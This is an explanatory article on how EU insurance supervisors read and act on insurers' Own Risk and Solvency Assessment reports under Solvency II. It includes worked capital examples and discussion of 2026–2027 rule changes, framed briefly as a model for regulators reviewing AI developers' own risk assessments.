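# How insurance supervisors use ORSA reports in Pillar 2 review, and what an AI regulator could copy

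## What an ORSA is and where it sits in insurance supervision

An Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's assessment of its risks and the capital it needs to cover them. Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' capital, governance and reporting, requires every insurer within its scope to carry out an ORSA and to give its supervisor an ORSA report with the results, methods and conclusions. The supervisor already has a required capital figure for each insurer, set by detailed legal rules. The ORSA report adds the insurer's own view of whether that figure suits its business.

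AI developers have started to write similar documents, in which they assess the severe risks of their own models and the safeguards against them. A regulator who receives one faces a problem that insurance supervisors have dealt with for about a decade. The firm knows its risks better than any outsider, but it also has an interest in understating them.

### The three pillars and the capital requirement

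Solvency II took effect on 1 January 2016 and, according to LexisNexis' *EU Solvency II*, created a single supervisory framework for insurers across the EU. Practitioners sort its rules into three pillars. Pillar 1 contains the quantitative rules on how insurers value their assets and liabilities, how much capital they must have, and what counts as capital. Pillar 2 covers governance, the ORSA and the supervisor's review of both. Pillar 3 covers reporting to supervisors and disclosure to the public.

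An insurer's own funds are the capital it has available to absorb losses. They are roughly the value of its assets minus its liabilities, plus some kinds of subordinated debt, which the insurer repays only after it has paid its policyholders. By far the largest liability is usually the technical provisions, the amount the insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay.

An insurer must hold enough own funds to cover its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Article 101 of the Solvency II Directive defines the SCR as the value-at-risk of the insurer's basic own funds at a 99.5% confidence level over one year. An insurer that holds exactly this amount should be able to absorb its losses over the next twelve months unless they are so large that they occur only about once in 200 years. The solvency ratio is own funds divided by the SCR, so an insurer with own funds of €150 million and an SCR of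 €100 million has a ratio of 150%. An insurer with a ratio below 100% is in breach of the SCR.

The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is a lower threshold, below which policyholders would face an unacceptable risk if the insurer kept operating. It is based on 85% confidence that the insurer can absorb its losses over one year, a looser standard than the SCR's. It must be between 25% and 45% of the SCR, subject to a minimum in euros. An insurer that falls below the MCR and cannot quickly restore its capital loses its licence.

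Most insurers calculate the SCR with the standard formula, which is the same for everyone. The insurer works out a separate capital charge for each family of risk, such as market risk (falls in the value of its investments) and non-life underwriting risk (claims on property, motor or liability policies that exceed what it expected). It then combines the charges with this expression:

Basic SCR = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ )

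Here SCRᵢ and SCRⱼ are the charges for two families of risk, and Corrᵢⱼ is the correlation between them, which EU law fixes in advance. Suppose the insurer above has market and non-life charges of €60 million each. With a correlation of 0.25, they combine to about €95 million rather than €120 million, because the two kinds of loss seldom occur together. Adding a €5 million charge for operational risk (failures of systems, staff and processes) brings the SCR to €100 million. The example leaves out tax effects and some smaller items.

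An insurer may instead calculate the SCR with its own internal model, either for all risks or only for some. The supervisor must approve the model first, and the 99.5% standard still applies.

### Why the formula needs a second view

EU lawmakers set the standard formula's charges and correlations for the European market as a whole, so they do not fit any one insurer exactly. The insurer in the example might cover buildings in a single coastal region and also have much of its money in property and local bonds there. One bad storm would then raise its claims and reduce the value of its investments at the same time. If the true correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.25, the combined charge would be about €112 million, and with operational risk the insurer would need €117 million. Its reported solvency ratio would still be 150%, because the formula would still use 0.25. The insurer is not free to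 change that correlation, but its own staff are best placed to notice that it is too low.

The SCR also looks only one year ahead and covers only risks that an insurer can quantify. *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which revised the EU law, gives climate change as an example of a risk that is hard to quantify or that materialises over a longer period than the SCR covers, and places such risks in the ORSA for that reason. A plan to enter a new market in two years' time also belongs in the ORSA, because this year's SCR does not reflect it.

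### The three assessments

Article 45 of the directive requires an ORSA to contain at least three assessments.

The insurer must assess its overall solvency needs given its specific risk profile, business strategy and board-approved risk limits. This assessment is the widest of the three and includes risks outside the SCR. The result need not be a sum of money, since more reinsurance or tighter controls may deal with a risk better than extra capital. The coastal insurer might conclude that it needs €117 million, or that it should sell its local property.

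The insurer must also assess whether it will comply continuously with the SCR, the Minimum Capital Requirement and the rules on technical provisions. A ratio of 150% on 31 December covers only that date, so the insurer has to project its own funds and requirements forward, usually over the years of its business plan, and test what happens if markets fall or claims rise during that period.

Lastly, it must assess how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions behind its SCR. An insurer on the standard formula asks whether the common charges and correlations, such as the correlation of 0.25, describe its own book. An insurer with an internal model asks the same of its model. *Solvency II* (2023), by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank and insurance supervisor, lists these subjects as four because it counts compliance on technical provisions separately.

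Insurers are meant to use the assessments in making decisions. Article 45 makes the ORSA an integral part of the insurer's business strategy, and De Nederlandsche Bank holds the board responsible for directing the process. An ORSA that the risk department writes once a year only for the supervisor does not meet the legal requirement, even if its calculations are sound.

### The ORSA report and its legal weight

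Article 306 of the Delegated Regulation, the European Commission's detailed rules under the directive, lists what the ORSA report must present:

- the qualitative and quantitative results of the ORSA, and the conclusions the insurer draws from them;
- the methods and main assumptions;
- the overall solvency needs, with a comparison between those needs, the regulatory capital requirements and the insurer's own funds;
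- qualitative information on how far the SCR calculation fails to reflect the insurer's quantifiable risks, with figures where the insurer has found significant deviations.

For the coastal insurer, the comparison would show a need of €117 million, an SCR of €100 million and own funds of €150 million. Beyond the list, insurers have a lot of freedom. De Nederlandsche Bank tells them that there is no prescribed form, so that they can fit the report to their own operations. As a result, two reports can both satisfy Article 306 and still be hard to compare.

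The insurer informs the supervisor of the results of its ORSA. It does not ask for approval, as it would for an internal model, and the supervisor does not certify the report as correct. The insurer's own figure does not become its legal requirement, so the coastal insurer's SCR stays at €100 million even if it writes €117 million in its report. De Nederlandsche Bank explains that the requirement can depart from the standard formula only through an approved internal model or a capital add-on, which is an amount the supervisor adds to the SCR by formal decision.

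This separation is useful because an insurer would hesitate to report a higher capital need if the higher number automatically became binding. The protection is incomplete, though, because insurers know that a supervisor may look into an add-on after reading in an ORSA report that the standard formula understates their risks.

### Who reviews the ORSA

Article 36 of the directive requires supervisors to review and evaluate the strategies, processes and reporting procedures that insurers use to comply with the law. This includes reviewing insurers' governance, capital and ability to assess their own risks. The supervisory review process is a cycle that starts with risk assessment, moves to detailed examination and ends with supervisory measures. Supervisors must have the power to make an insurer fix the weaknesses they find, and they decide how often and how deeply to review each insurer based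 on the nature, scale and complexity of its business.

National supervisors license insurers, receive the ORSA reports, carry out inspections and make the decisions that bind a particular company. At EU level, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) drafts technical standards for the European Commission to adopt, issues guidelines to national supervisors and insurers, and reviews how national supervisors work.

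EIOPA's guidelines are not law. The directive's original 2009 text on EUR-Lex describes the guidelines of EIOPA's predecessor, a committee of national supervisors, as "non-legally binding", but requires member states to ensure that their supervisors take due account of them. Under EIOPA's founding regulation, a national supervisor that does not intend to follow a guideline must tell EIOPA why. Much of the detail on how to conduct and review an ORSA is in the guidelines, which is why their length became a subject of dispute in 2026.

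### The law in December 2026

Solvency II's new rules for insurers apply from 30 January 2027 under Directive (EU) 2025/2, which has been in force since January 2025. In February 2026 the Commission followed with Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269, which amends the existing Delegated Regulation and streamlines parts of insurers' narrative reporting, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). In the same month EIOPA issued new guidelines for supervisors. Its *Revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2026) will replace the 2015 version, also on 30 January 2027. On 24 November 2026, CEO Magazyn Polska's *Solvency II 2027. EIOPA sprawdzi inwestycje i dywidendy* (2026) still gave that date as the start of the new capital rules.

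The revision keeps the three assessments and adds more subjects to the ORSA. Insurers will have to analyse the macroeconomic situation and possible developments in financial markets, and assess whether they could pay their obligations as they fall due, even under stress. At least every three years, an insurer with material exposure to climate change must also analyse two or more long-term scenarios, including one with warming below 2°C and one with warming significantly above it.

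A supervisor may also make a reasoned request for an analysis of how wider financial risks could affect the insurer and how the insurer's own activities could create such risks. The European Parliament and Council expect supervisors to combine these analyses across the market and tell insurers what to consider in their next ORSA. With fifty ORSA reports, a supervisor can see that fifty insurers hold the same bonds, which none of them could see alone.

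The 2009 directive requires an ORSA "regularly", which supervisors such as De Nederlandsche Bank take to mean at least once a year. From 30 January 2027 the directive will require one every year. Small and non-complex insurers, and certain captives (insurers that cover only the risks of their own corporate group), will then be able to carry one out every two years, unless the supervisor concludes that a particular company needs one more often. Every insurer must still carry out a new ORSA without delay after any significant change in its risk profile.

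The criteria for "small and non-complex" are strict enough to keep out insurers with unusual risks. A non-life insurer, for example, may write no more than €100 million in premiums a year, and its premiums must have covered its claims and expenses on average over three years. It must also comply with its SCR and stay within limits on investment risk, foreign business and the reinsurance it accepts. A life insurer's technical provisions may not exceed €1 billion. Insurers with an internal model never qualify. An insurer that meets the criteria for two consecutive years notifies its supervisor, who normally has two months to object. The supervisor can later withdraw the relief, giving written reasons, if the insurer is likely to breach its SCR within three months, if its governance is ineffective or if its risk profile has changed materially.

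EIOPA's guidelines are less settled. In April 2026, EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) proposed to shorten 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA and the system of governance. EIOPA had already cut nine other sets. The plan was to delete about 83 of the 294 guidelines in the 13 sets, or 28%, as Hadjistyllis (2026) reported for the Actuarial Association of Europe in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*. EIOPA argued that these guidelines either repeated the revised law or described what everyone already did. The actuaries replied that practice may be consistent because the guidelines exist. This is a fair point, but it is hard to test before the guidelines are deleted, because supervisors would see the same uniform practice whether or not it depended on them.

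EIOPA's final decision on the ORSA guidelines is only partly clear. The final guidelines that EIOPA (2026) published on 15 July cover liquidity, group solvency and reporting, among other things, but not the ORSA or governance. By late September, however, EIOPA counted 25 sets of guidelines that it had revised and shortened by about a third, according to Inese's *Eiopa avanza en la reducción de cargas administrativas para el seguro*, a report in the Spanish trade press. That total is hard to reach without most of the 13 sets from April, so EIOPA has probably shortened the ORSA guidelines too. But Inese does not list the sets, and it is uncertain which ORSA guidelines will go. Any cuts would take effect with the revised law on 30 January 2027 and would leave Articles 36 and 45 unchanged.

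## How a supervisor reads an ORSA report and discusses it with the insurer

### Arrival and first reading

Under Article 312 of the Delegated Regulation, an insurer must send its supervisor the ORSA report within two weeks of concluding the assessment. EU law sets no common date for finishing the assessment, and EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) acknowledges that annual reports reach supervisors at different times across Europe. Insurers are supposed to time the ORSA so that they can use the results in their business planning, and planning cycles differ. The varied timing suits insurers but is awkward for the supervisor, who may have to compare one company's June figures with another's from December.

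*Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), describes in detail what happens next. The IAIS sets global standards for insurance supervision. It wrote the note mainly for emerging markets that are still building their capital rules, so the note is a guide to common practice, not a record of what any EU supervisor does. It advises supervisors to spend most of their time on large, complex or risky insurers and, within each report, to focus on the risks that could most damage solvency.

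On a first reading, a supervisor can check whether the board signed off the report, what has changed since last year, which risks the insurer ranks highest, and how low the solvency ratio falls in the worst scenario. Some supervisors ask for the report with tracked changes to make this easier. A supervisor can spot an alarming number in a quick reading, but not a risk that the insurer left out of the report.

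For the closer reading, EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a presentation to Irish actuaries, lists topics on which a supervisor should have a view. They include the insurer's market position and growth targets, how its own view of each category of risk differs from the standard formula, and whether it could really raise capital or buy more reinsurance in a crisis, when many other companies would be trying to do the same.

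### The completeness checklist

Supervisors often use a checklist to see whether the report covers what the law requires. In the EU, the natural basis for it is the list in Article 306. A junior member of staff can do this check quickly, and software can do part of it. It will immediately show, for example, whether the report lacks a comparison between the insurer's solvency needs and its own funds.

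A Swedish survey shows that a completed checklist may mean little. For *Insurance Undertakings' Own Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2019), Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, sent a questionnaire to 31 life and non-life insurers of different sizes and visited three of them. All 31 had a board-approved ORSA policy. At 27 of them, internal audit or another control function had audited the process. All 31 reported that they had passed the results on to the relevant staff.

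Yet Finansinspektionen concluded that many insurers based their assessment of overall solvency needs on the standard formula rather than on their own risks. An insurer that copies the formula's result has not carried out that assessment. EIOPA had found the same overreliance when it reviewed ORSA practice across the EU as of the end of 2016.

The coastal insurer from the previous section could also copy its SCR of €100 million into "overall solvency needs", add a page on methods and satisfy every line of the checklist. To notice the problem, the supervisor would have to know that the company insures buildings and owns property in the same region, and ask why the two numbers are identical.

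### Comparison with reported figures and last year's report

The supervisor already has data on each insurer from its regular reporting and published accounts. The IAIS recommends checking that the figures in the ORSA report agree with both, then reviewing the projected balance sheets and capital requirements. If the coastal insurer reported own funds of €150 million at year-end but its ORSA projections start from €165 million, the insurer has to explain the difference.

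The projections are usually more interesting than the starting point. Suppose the coastal insurer plans to increase its premiums by 20% a year for three years, or 73% in total. If the €60 million charge for non-life underwriting risk grows at the same rate, it will reach about €104 million. Combining this with an unchanged market charge, at the same correlation of 0.25, and adding €5 million for operational risk gives an SCR of about €137 million. With own funds still at €150 million, the solvency ratio falls from 150% to 109%. If the ORSA report shows this growth plan alongside a steady ratio of 150%, the insurer must be assuming that it will earn or raise a lot of new capital, and the supervisor can ask where that capital will come from.

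This comparison depends on the reported figures being right. If an insurer has underestimated its future claims, its accounts and its ORSA report will probably contain the same error and so will match.

Earlier ORSA reports give the supervisor evidence that the insurer cannot revise. The supervisor can compare last year's forecast with what happened and check whether the insurer took the measures it promised. If one of last year's top five risks is missing from the new report, the supervisor should ask why, because the insurer may have dealt with the risk or may simply have stopped writing about it. An almost unchanged report is harder to interpret, since the business may be stable or the risk department may have sent the board the old text with new dates.

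### Comparison with similar insurers

ORSA reports differ so much in form that ranking them all would mean little. The IAIS suggests grouping insurers by size, complexity and type, and comparing a few features within each group: the top risks, the number and kind of stress tests, the emerging risks, and the actions management would take in response. For example, if nine of ten regional property insurers test for two severe storms in one year and the tenth tests for only one, the supervisor can ask the tenth why it left out the second storm.

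A supervisor can compare ORSA reports more easily when every insurer answers some of the same questions. In 2024 the Peruvian supervisor ran a first ORSA pilot and gave insurers standard templates. Each insurer had to present a baseline scenario calculated with the national capital model, a free scenario for which it could use its own model, and four interest-rate scenarios, with rises and falls of one and two percentage points. The IAIS reports that the templates and the shared model made the results much easier to compare. In the free scenario, insurers applied their own models mainly to the risk of changes in credit spreads.

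EU supervisors have had more difficulty with climate scenarios. EIOPA published an opinion in April 2021 on how to supervise their use in the ORSA. Its *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) found significant progress in bringing climate risks into the ORSA, but continuing problems with the quality, consistency and comparability of the work. Some of these problems are unavoidable while insurers choose their own methods.

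A supervisor who compares insurers with each other can only find the ones that differ from the rest. If all ten property insurers have bought the same flood model and the model is wrong, their reports will look similar and the comparison won't reveal the error.

### Stress scenarios and two hypothetical insurers

A stress test in an ORSA shows what would happen to the insurer's capital if something went badly wrong. EIOPA wants insurers to test enough scenarios and to make them plausible, detailed and severe enough. It also expects reverse stress tests, in which the insurer starts from its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it. In the 2016 review, EIOPA found that insurers needed to improve the quality of both kinds of test. Many had also failed to connect the risks they listed with their business model or with anything management planned to do.

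The supervisor checks whether the list of top risks matches the list of scenarios. The IAIS uses two fictional insurers to illustrate what an ORSA report can contain.

| | Life insurer | Non-life insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Medium-sized; annuities and term life insurance | Small; property and motor insurance |
| Risks rated high | Operational: old IT systems and recent cyber incidents | Insurance: losses from extreme weather, with limited reinsurance |
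| Risks rated medium | Interest rates; BBB-rated corporate bonds | Operational: manual claims processing and old systems |
| Solvency ratio today | 145% | 180% |
| Insurer's own target | 160% | 150% |
| Ratio after the stress | 120%, after an interest-rate shock | 90%, after a claims shock |
| Planned measures | Diversify investments; upgrade IT | Expand regionally; upgrade IT |

A supervisor who looked only at today's ratios would worry about the life insurer. Its ratio is lower and 15 percentage points below its own target, while the non-life insurer's ratio is 30 points above its target.

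The stress tests reverse this. Suppose both insurers have an SCR of €100 million and the shock does not change it. The life insurer's own funds fall by €25 million, from €145 million to €120 million, which is still €20 million above the requirement. The non-life insurer's own funds fall by half, from €180 million to €90 million, which leaves it €10 million short. If losses grow in proportion to the shock, the life insurer's ratio would reach 100% at 1.8 times the shock it tested, and the non-life insurer's at 89% of its own.

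The non-life insurer's plans for regional expansion and new IT systems do not help much either, because they would not limit its claims after a bad storm the way more reinsurance would. Expansion could spread its exposure over a wider area, but it would also increase the capital requirement, and the new regions might have the same bad weather. The IAIS describes this insurer's solvency as under strain in climate-related scenarios "without mitigation in place", and the life insurer's risk profile as sound, with some elevated exposures. The IAIS does not rank the two insurers, but a supervisor with time for only one meeting should see the non-life insurer first.

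This conclusion depends on how likely the shocks are, which the IAIS does not specify. If the claims shock would happen once in a thousand years and the interest-rate shock once in ten, the figures of 90% and 120% are not comparable. The SCR is a rough benchmark, at least under Solvency II, where it should cover an insurer's losses from all causes in a 1-in-200 year. A single claims shock that uses up 90% of that amount is either very rare or a sign that the SCR is too low for this insurer. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the insurer already has high losses from extreme weather and little reinsurance. The most useful question for the supervisor to ask is how often the insurer expects a year like the one it tested.

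The life insurer's report has a different weakness, which is easy to miss because its stressed ratio looks healthy. It rates operational risk as high and interest-rate risk as medium, but gives a stress result only for interest rates. A reader can't tell what a serious cyberattack on those old IT systems would cost. The supervisor should ask for that scenario before relying on the 120%.

### Whether the board used the result

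De Nederlandsche Bank expects both the management board and the internal audit department to take part in drawing up the ORSA and to know all the material risks. Finansinspektionen lists more specific tasks for a board, such as deciding how to design the stress tests, choosing the methods and questioning the results. It does not consider it enough for a board just to approve the policy and the final report.

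It is difficult to tell from documents whether a board did any of this. Most of the Swedish insurers in the survey said they had taken the results into account in managing capital, planning the business and developing products. But Finansinspektionen reported that it often could not tell from ORSA reports and board minutes how the board had been involved or how the insurer used the ORSA in its decisions. It suspected that many boards were not involved enough, and its main reason was that the insurers' solvency assessments reflected so little of their own business. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since an active board can also approve a poor method.

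Eleven of the 31 insurers had outsourced all or part of the ORSA work, sometimes to another company in the same group. Swedish law allows this, and a small insurer may get better calculations from a consultant than from its own staff. But a consultant's report is not good evidence of what the directors understand, and the IAIS warns that outsourcing can prevent an insurer from developing its own expertise.

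A better test is whether the ORSA changed any decisions. Finansinspektionen's examples of good use include setting dividends, reinsurance cover and growth targets. If the non-life insurer's board saw the 90% figure in October and bought more reinsurance in December, the ORSA probably influenced the decision. If it paid a large dividend instead, the supervisor would need to meet the directors to find out how they had discussed the stress test and why they went ahead. They might have had a good reason, such as a firm promise of capital from the owners.

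### Feedback letters and meetings

After the review, the supervisor writes a formal letter to the insurer and a more detailed internal memo, according to the IAIS. The letter covers the report's strengths, the areas to improve and any follow-up the supervisor requires. In a letter to the non-life insurer, the supervisor might praise it for testing its largest risk, then ask for the estimated frequency of the claims shock, the price of extra reinsurance and an account of what the board decided. It might set a date for some of these answers and leave the rest for the next ORSA report, in which the supervisor can check whether the insurer has made the changes.

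The supervisor may also discuss the findings with the board and senior managers. The IAIS considers these meetings instrumental in getting insurers to pay more attention to the ORSA and in helping supervisors learn more about how the company manages its risks. A director who can explain without notes why the stressed ratio is 90%, and what the company would do about it, has probably read the report. In a meeting, the supervisor can also follow up an evasive answer immediately instead of writing another letter. But a director who answers well may just be a good speaker, and meetings take up experienced staff's time.

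From the start of Solvency II in 2016, Finansinspektionen used its regular dialogue with insurers to give its views on the content of their ORSA reports, but not on the methods and processes behind them. When it kept finding the same shortcomings, it carried out its survey and visits, and then published its expectations with examples of good practice. Insurers that had not taken part could also compare their own ORSAs with these expectations.

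Dutch insurers choose the form of their reports, whereas Peru started with templates and prescribed scenarios. According to the IAIS, some supervisors begin with a template to help small insurers and withdraw it as the reports improve. Others introduce one after several years because they want data that is easier to process.

It is unclear how quickly feedback improves the reports. The IAIS believes they get better over successive years, and in 2018 EIOPA described good progress at most insurers. But Finansinspektionen was still criticising overreliance on the standard formula in 2019, after three years of dialogue. Part of the difficulty is on the supervisors' side. ORSA reports are long and differ from one another, so they take a long time to review, and the IAIS notes that staff who do not fully understand the purpose of an ORSA review them inconsistently. Two insurers with the same weakness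 may therefore receive different letters. The IAIS recommends continuing training and a quality check within the supervisory authority.

### Questions about the whole market

Supervisors can also raise the revised directive's macroprudential analysis, which covers risks that pass between an insurer and the wider financial system. They are most likely to request it from large insurers, because small ones seldom have enough assets to move a market.

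An insurer's ordinary stress test leaves out the effect of other insurers selling the same assets at the same time. A large life insurer might plan to sell €5 billion of corporate bonds if bond prices fall. That may work if it is the only seller, but if four competitors have the same plan, their combined sales will push prices down further and each insurer will raise less cash than it expected. A supervisor with all five ORSA reports can add up the planned sales and tell each insurer to repeat its test with lower prices.

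The IAIS accepts that supervisors may also specify assumptions for stress tests, such as a recession or very high claims, to get consistent results and prepare the industry for a shared shock. It wants insurers to develop their own scenarios too, because a scenario designed for the whole market will miss the risks of a particular company. The usefulness of a macroprudential request will depend on whether the supervisor has staff who can combine insurers' answers and send them the result before the next ORSA.

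### Sharing group reports among supervisors

Large insurance groups operate in several countries, each with its own supervisor. These supervisors meet in a college, where they exchange information and coordinate their work on one group. The group supervisor, usually from the parent company's country, receives the group ORSA report. A supervisor of a subsidiary abroad might previously have known the group supervisor's assessment without having read the report.

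EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on the exchange of information* (April 2026) adds provisions on sharing group ORSA reports within supervisory colleges. These apply from 30 January 2027, and the 2015 guidelines remain in force until then. According to EIOPA's announcement (2026), the aim is to improve supervisors' collective understanding of a group's risks, with strict confidentiality safeguards and no new reporting by insurers.

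The July 2025 draft suggests how much choice supervisors wanted to keep. EIOPA wrote in the introduction to its *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on exchange of information* (2025) that supervisors should exchange the group report systematically. But the draft guideline said only that supervisors "may agree" to exchange the report, in addition to the group supervisor's assessment, if they consider it relevant, taking into account the size and complexity of the group's risks. A supervisor who wanted the report would therefore still have needed the others' agreement.

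The supervisor of a subsidiary can find things in the full group report that a summary leaves out. For example, the group may assume that it could move €200 million out of the subsidiary in a crisis, while the subsidiary's own ORSA report treats the same money as protection for local policyholders. Someone who reads only one of the reports may not notice the conflict. EIOPA also wants supervisors to judge the size and credibility of a group's diversification benefits, meaning the capital it saves because its companies are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. A local supervisor may know of connections between these companies that the group supervisor does not.

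### Whose document is it?

The more a supervisor asks for in an ORSA, the less clear it is that the ORSA is the insurer's own assessment. Insurers and EIOPA argued about this during the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2020, EIOPA (2020) consulted on a statement of what supervisors should expect from ORSAs in the pandemic. EIOPA wanted to balance respecting the ORSA as the insurer's own exercise with making supervisory expectations clear.

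In March 2021 Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, argued that the insurer alone is responsible for the content, methods and level of detail of its ORSA report, and that general requirements from EIOPA would undermine this. It also argued that if supervisors across Europe all asked for the same pandemic analysis, insurers would concentrate on satisfying the guidance and neglect their other significant risks. It objected as well to a reference to "internally set solvency limits".

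In response, EIOPA kept most of its expectations and left insurers some freedom in how to apply them. It addressed its final statement of June 2021 to national supervisors, and according to an accompanying note, insurers have to comply with their own supervisor's rules. The statement lists conditions and effects to consider only as far as they are relevant to the particular insurer. The insurer also decides whether the pandemic calls for an ORSA outside the yearly cycle. EIOPA removed the phrase about internally set limits but still refers to a solvency target that insurers impose on themselves.

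EIOPA expected most insurers to look at least three years ahead. An insurer with material exposure to the pandemic should consider several scenarios of different severity and document the main uncertainties, including possible court cases over what its policies covered. It should also recalculate its own funds and SCR for each scenario, in proportion to its size and the importance of the results. If the ratio of own funds to SCR might fall below the insurer's own target, it should prepare measures in response and consider whether they would still be available in a crisis. EIOPA also wrote that the recommendations would apply, with adaptations, in similar situations, and EIOPA (2021) repeated this when announcing the statement in July.

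Insurance Europe had a point about attention, because a four-person risk department that spends two months on a supervisor's scenario has less time for the risks that only it knows about. But insurers that were free to choose their own approach have not reliably produced individual reports. Finansinspektionen found that many based their assessments on the standard formula, even though the law required them to use their own risk profile. A supervisor may get more individual reports by asking insurers in its guidance to explain how they differ from the average, whereas prescribing a scenario with fixed parameters tends to make reports more alike.

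Insurance Europe was more favourable to guidance in 2026. When EIOPA proposed shortening its guidelines, the federation's response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), supported removing duplication but warned against deleting explanations that insurers rely on, especially small insurers and new entrants. It asked EIOPA to keep the ORSA guidelines clear about how insurers should integrate the ORSA into their strategic decisions, and to support consistent supervision. This is compatible with the 2021 objection, because an insurer can dislike being told which scenario to run and still want to know in advance what its supervisor will criticise. If the guidelines disappear while supervisors keep the same expectations, insurers will have to learn those expectations from feedback letters.

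### Why insurers may hold back

All these checks work better if the insurer is frank. An ORSA report contains information about the future, such as emerging risks and projected solvency, that the supervisor cannot easily get elsewhere. The IAIS warns that insurers will share it openly only if they trust the supervisor and do not fear punishment for what they disclose.

The coastal insurer's risk manager believes that it needs €117 million of capital, €17 million more than its SCR. Suppose that if the insurer includes this figure in its ORSA report, there is a 50% chance that the supervisor will make it hold the extra €17 million, an expected increase of €8.5 million. If the insurer leaves the figure out, there may be only a 10% chance that the supervisor discovers the gap and imposes the same amount, an expected increase of €1.7 million. An insurer that cares only about its capital requirement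 would leave it out.

The supervisor can change this calculation by responding to an open admission with a discussion, and by accepting a credible plan to sell property or buy reinsurance instead of immediately demanding capital. It can also get better at finding what insurers leave out, and treat concealment more severely than disclosure. In the example, if disclosure led to extra capital only 10% of the time and the supervisor discovered hidden gaps 30% of the time, disclosure would cost the insurer less on average, even with no additional penalty for concealment.

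Peer comparison needs particular care for this reason. A frank insurer may list twelve material risks where its competitors list five, and a supervisor who counts risks will conclude, sometimes correctly, that it is the riskiest company in the group. But if the competitors sell the same products in the same region, the supervisor would do better to ask why their reports omit the other seven.

Confidentiality lets an insurer tell its supervisor about a weakness without telling its competitors and customers. The US definition of the ORSA, which the IAIS quotes, describes it as a confidential internal assessment. EU insurers give the ORSA report to their supervisor and publish a separate report on their solvency and financial condition, which includes some information about the ORSA. EIOPA has asked insurers to make that information specific to the company, even if they describe only the process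 and not the outcome. The disadvantage of confidentiality is that no outsider can compare the ORSA report with what later happened and point out that the insurer, or the supervisor, missed something.

A supervisor cannot promise that it won't act on what it reads. If the non-life insurer discloses that one bad storm season would leave it below its capital requirement, its policyholders need someone to act. In 2018 EIOPA advised insurers to show how they manage their risks rather than hide them. This works well for an insurer that has a remedy. An insurer that has found a serious problem it cannot afford to fix has the strongest reason to leave it out of the report, but it is also the insurer the supervisor most needs to hear from.

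## How the report shapes an insurer's risk class and supervisory plan

After reading the year's ORSA reports, a supervisor has to divide its staff's time among the insurers, and EIOPA's guidelines set out a method for doing so. The supervisor gives each insurer an impact class, based on how much harm its failure would cause, and a risk class, based on how poorly it could withstand its risks. It then uses both classes to write a supervisory plan, a schedule of analyses, meetings and inspections for that insurer. The ORSA report provides some of the evidence for the risk class and helps the supervisor decide what to examine.

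### The stages of the review

EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/016* (2014), which contains the guidelines now in force, divides the supervisory review process into three stages. In the first, the risk assessment framework, the supervisor assesses the information it has, sets the two classes and writes the plan. In the second, the detailed review, staff carry out the plan and concentrate on the risks they have identified. In the third, supervisory measures, the supervisor decides how serious any weaknesses are, tells the insurer in writing what to fix and by when, and checks that it does so.

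Supervisors can change this order when they need to. If an ORSA report reveals a serious weakness, the supervisor can take measures without waiting for an inspection. If an inspection finds something new, staff can revise the insurer's class.

The revised guidelines for 2027 keep these stages. When EIOPA (2026) published them in February, it listed new sections on business model analysis, joint inspections, early intervention, recovery planning and how insurers treat customers, as well as guidance on IT, cyber and sustainability risks. The July 2025 draft describes the new steps in detail. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA then changed some of the wording in response to comments but not the overall approach, so the draft is a good guide to the new process, although details may differ in the final text.

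### The impact class

The impact class runs from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) and reflects how much an insurer's failure would harm its policyholders and the market, regardless of how likely that failure is. A large, healthy insurer can therefore be in impact class 4 and risk class 1.

Each supervisor sets the impact class by its own method, but must apply that method to every insurer. Size is usually a major factor. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2025) suggests measuring it by total assets, technical provisions, gross premiums or the number of policyholders. Under the draft, supervisors would reassess the class at least once a year in principle, and after an extraordinary event such as a large merger.

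An insurer's size can be a misleading measure, because a small insurer may be the only one that offers a particular kind of cover. EIOPA therefore includes the type of activity among its criteria and lets supervisors override the result based on the figures. It expects them to support any override with objective evidence and put it through their internal approval process.

The small non-life insurer from the previous section would probably be in impact class 1 based on premiums alone. But suppose it insures most of the homes on one stretch of coast because larger companies have stopped selling storm cover there. If it failed, thousands of households would be unable to replace their insurance. A supervisor could reasonably move it to class 4, citing local market shares.

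In 2014, respondents to EIOPA's consultation wanted each supervisor to choose its own classification system, and argued that four compulsory classes might conflict with national law. EIOPA refused, replying that the classes were part of supervisors' internal processes, outside the scope of national law, and that a common scale was particularly important for international groups. A common scale helps supervisors talk to each other, but they use different methods to place insurers on it, so an insurer in class 3 in one country might be in class 2 in another. When supervisors of the same group exchange their results, EIOPA expects them to be able to explain why they assigned each class.

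### The risk class and the five areas behind it

An insurer in risk class 1 is among the best able to withstand its risks, and one in class 4 is among the least able. EIOPA expects supervisors to consider five areas before choosing a class:

- business and performance, including growth in premiums and the results of underwriting and investment;
- the system of governance, including the ORSA;
- the risk profile, meaning the size and kind of the insurer's risks;
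- the valuation of assets, technical provisions and other liabilities;
- capital management, including the solvency ratio and how it is likely to develop.

Under the draft, supervisors first look at an insurer's gross risk, before any protection, and then judge how much its reinsurance, hedging and controls reduce that risk. This matters when two insurers have the same net risk but, for example, one sells little storm cover and the other sells a lot and might depend on a single reinsurer to pay most of the claims.

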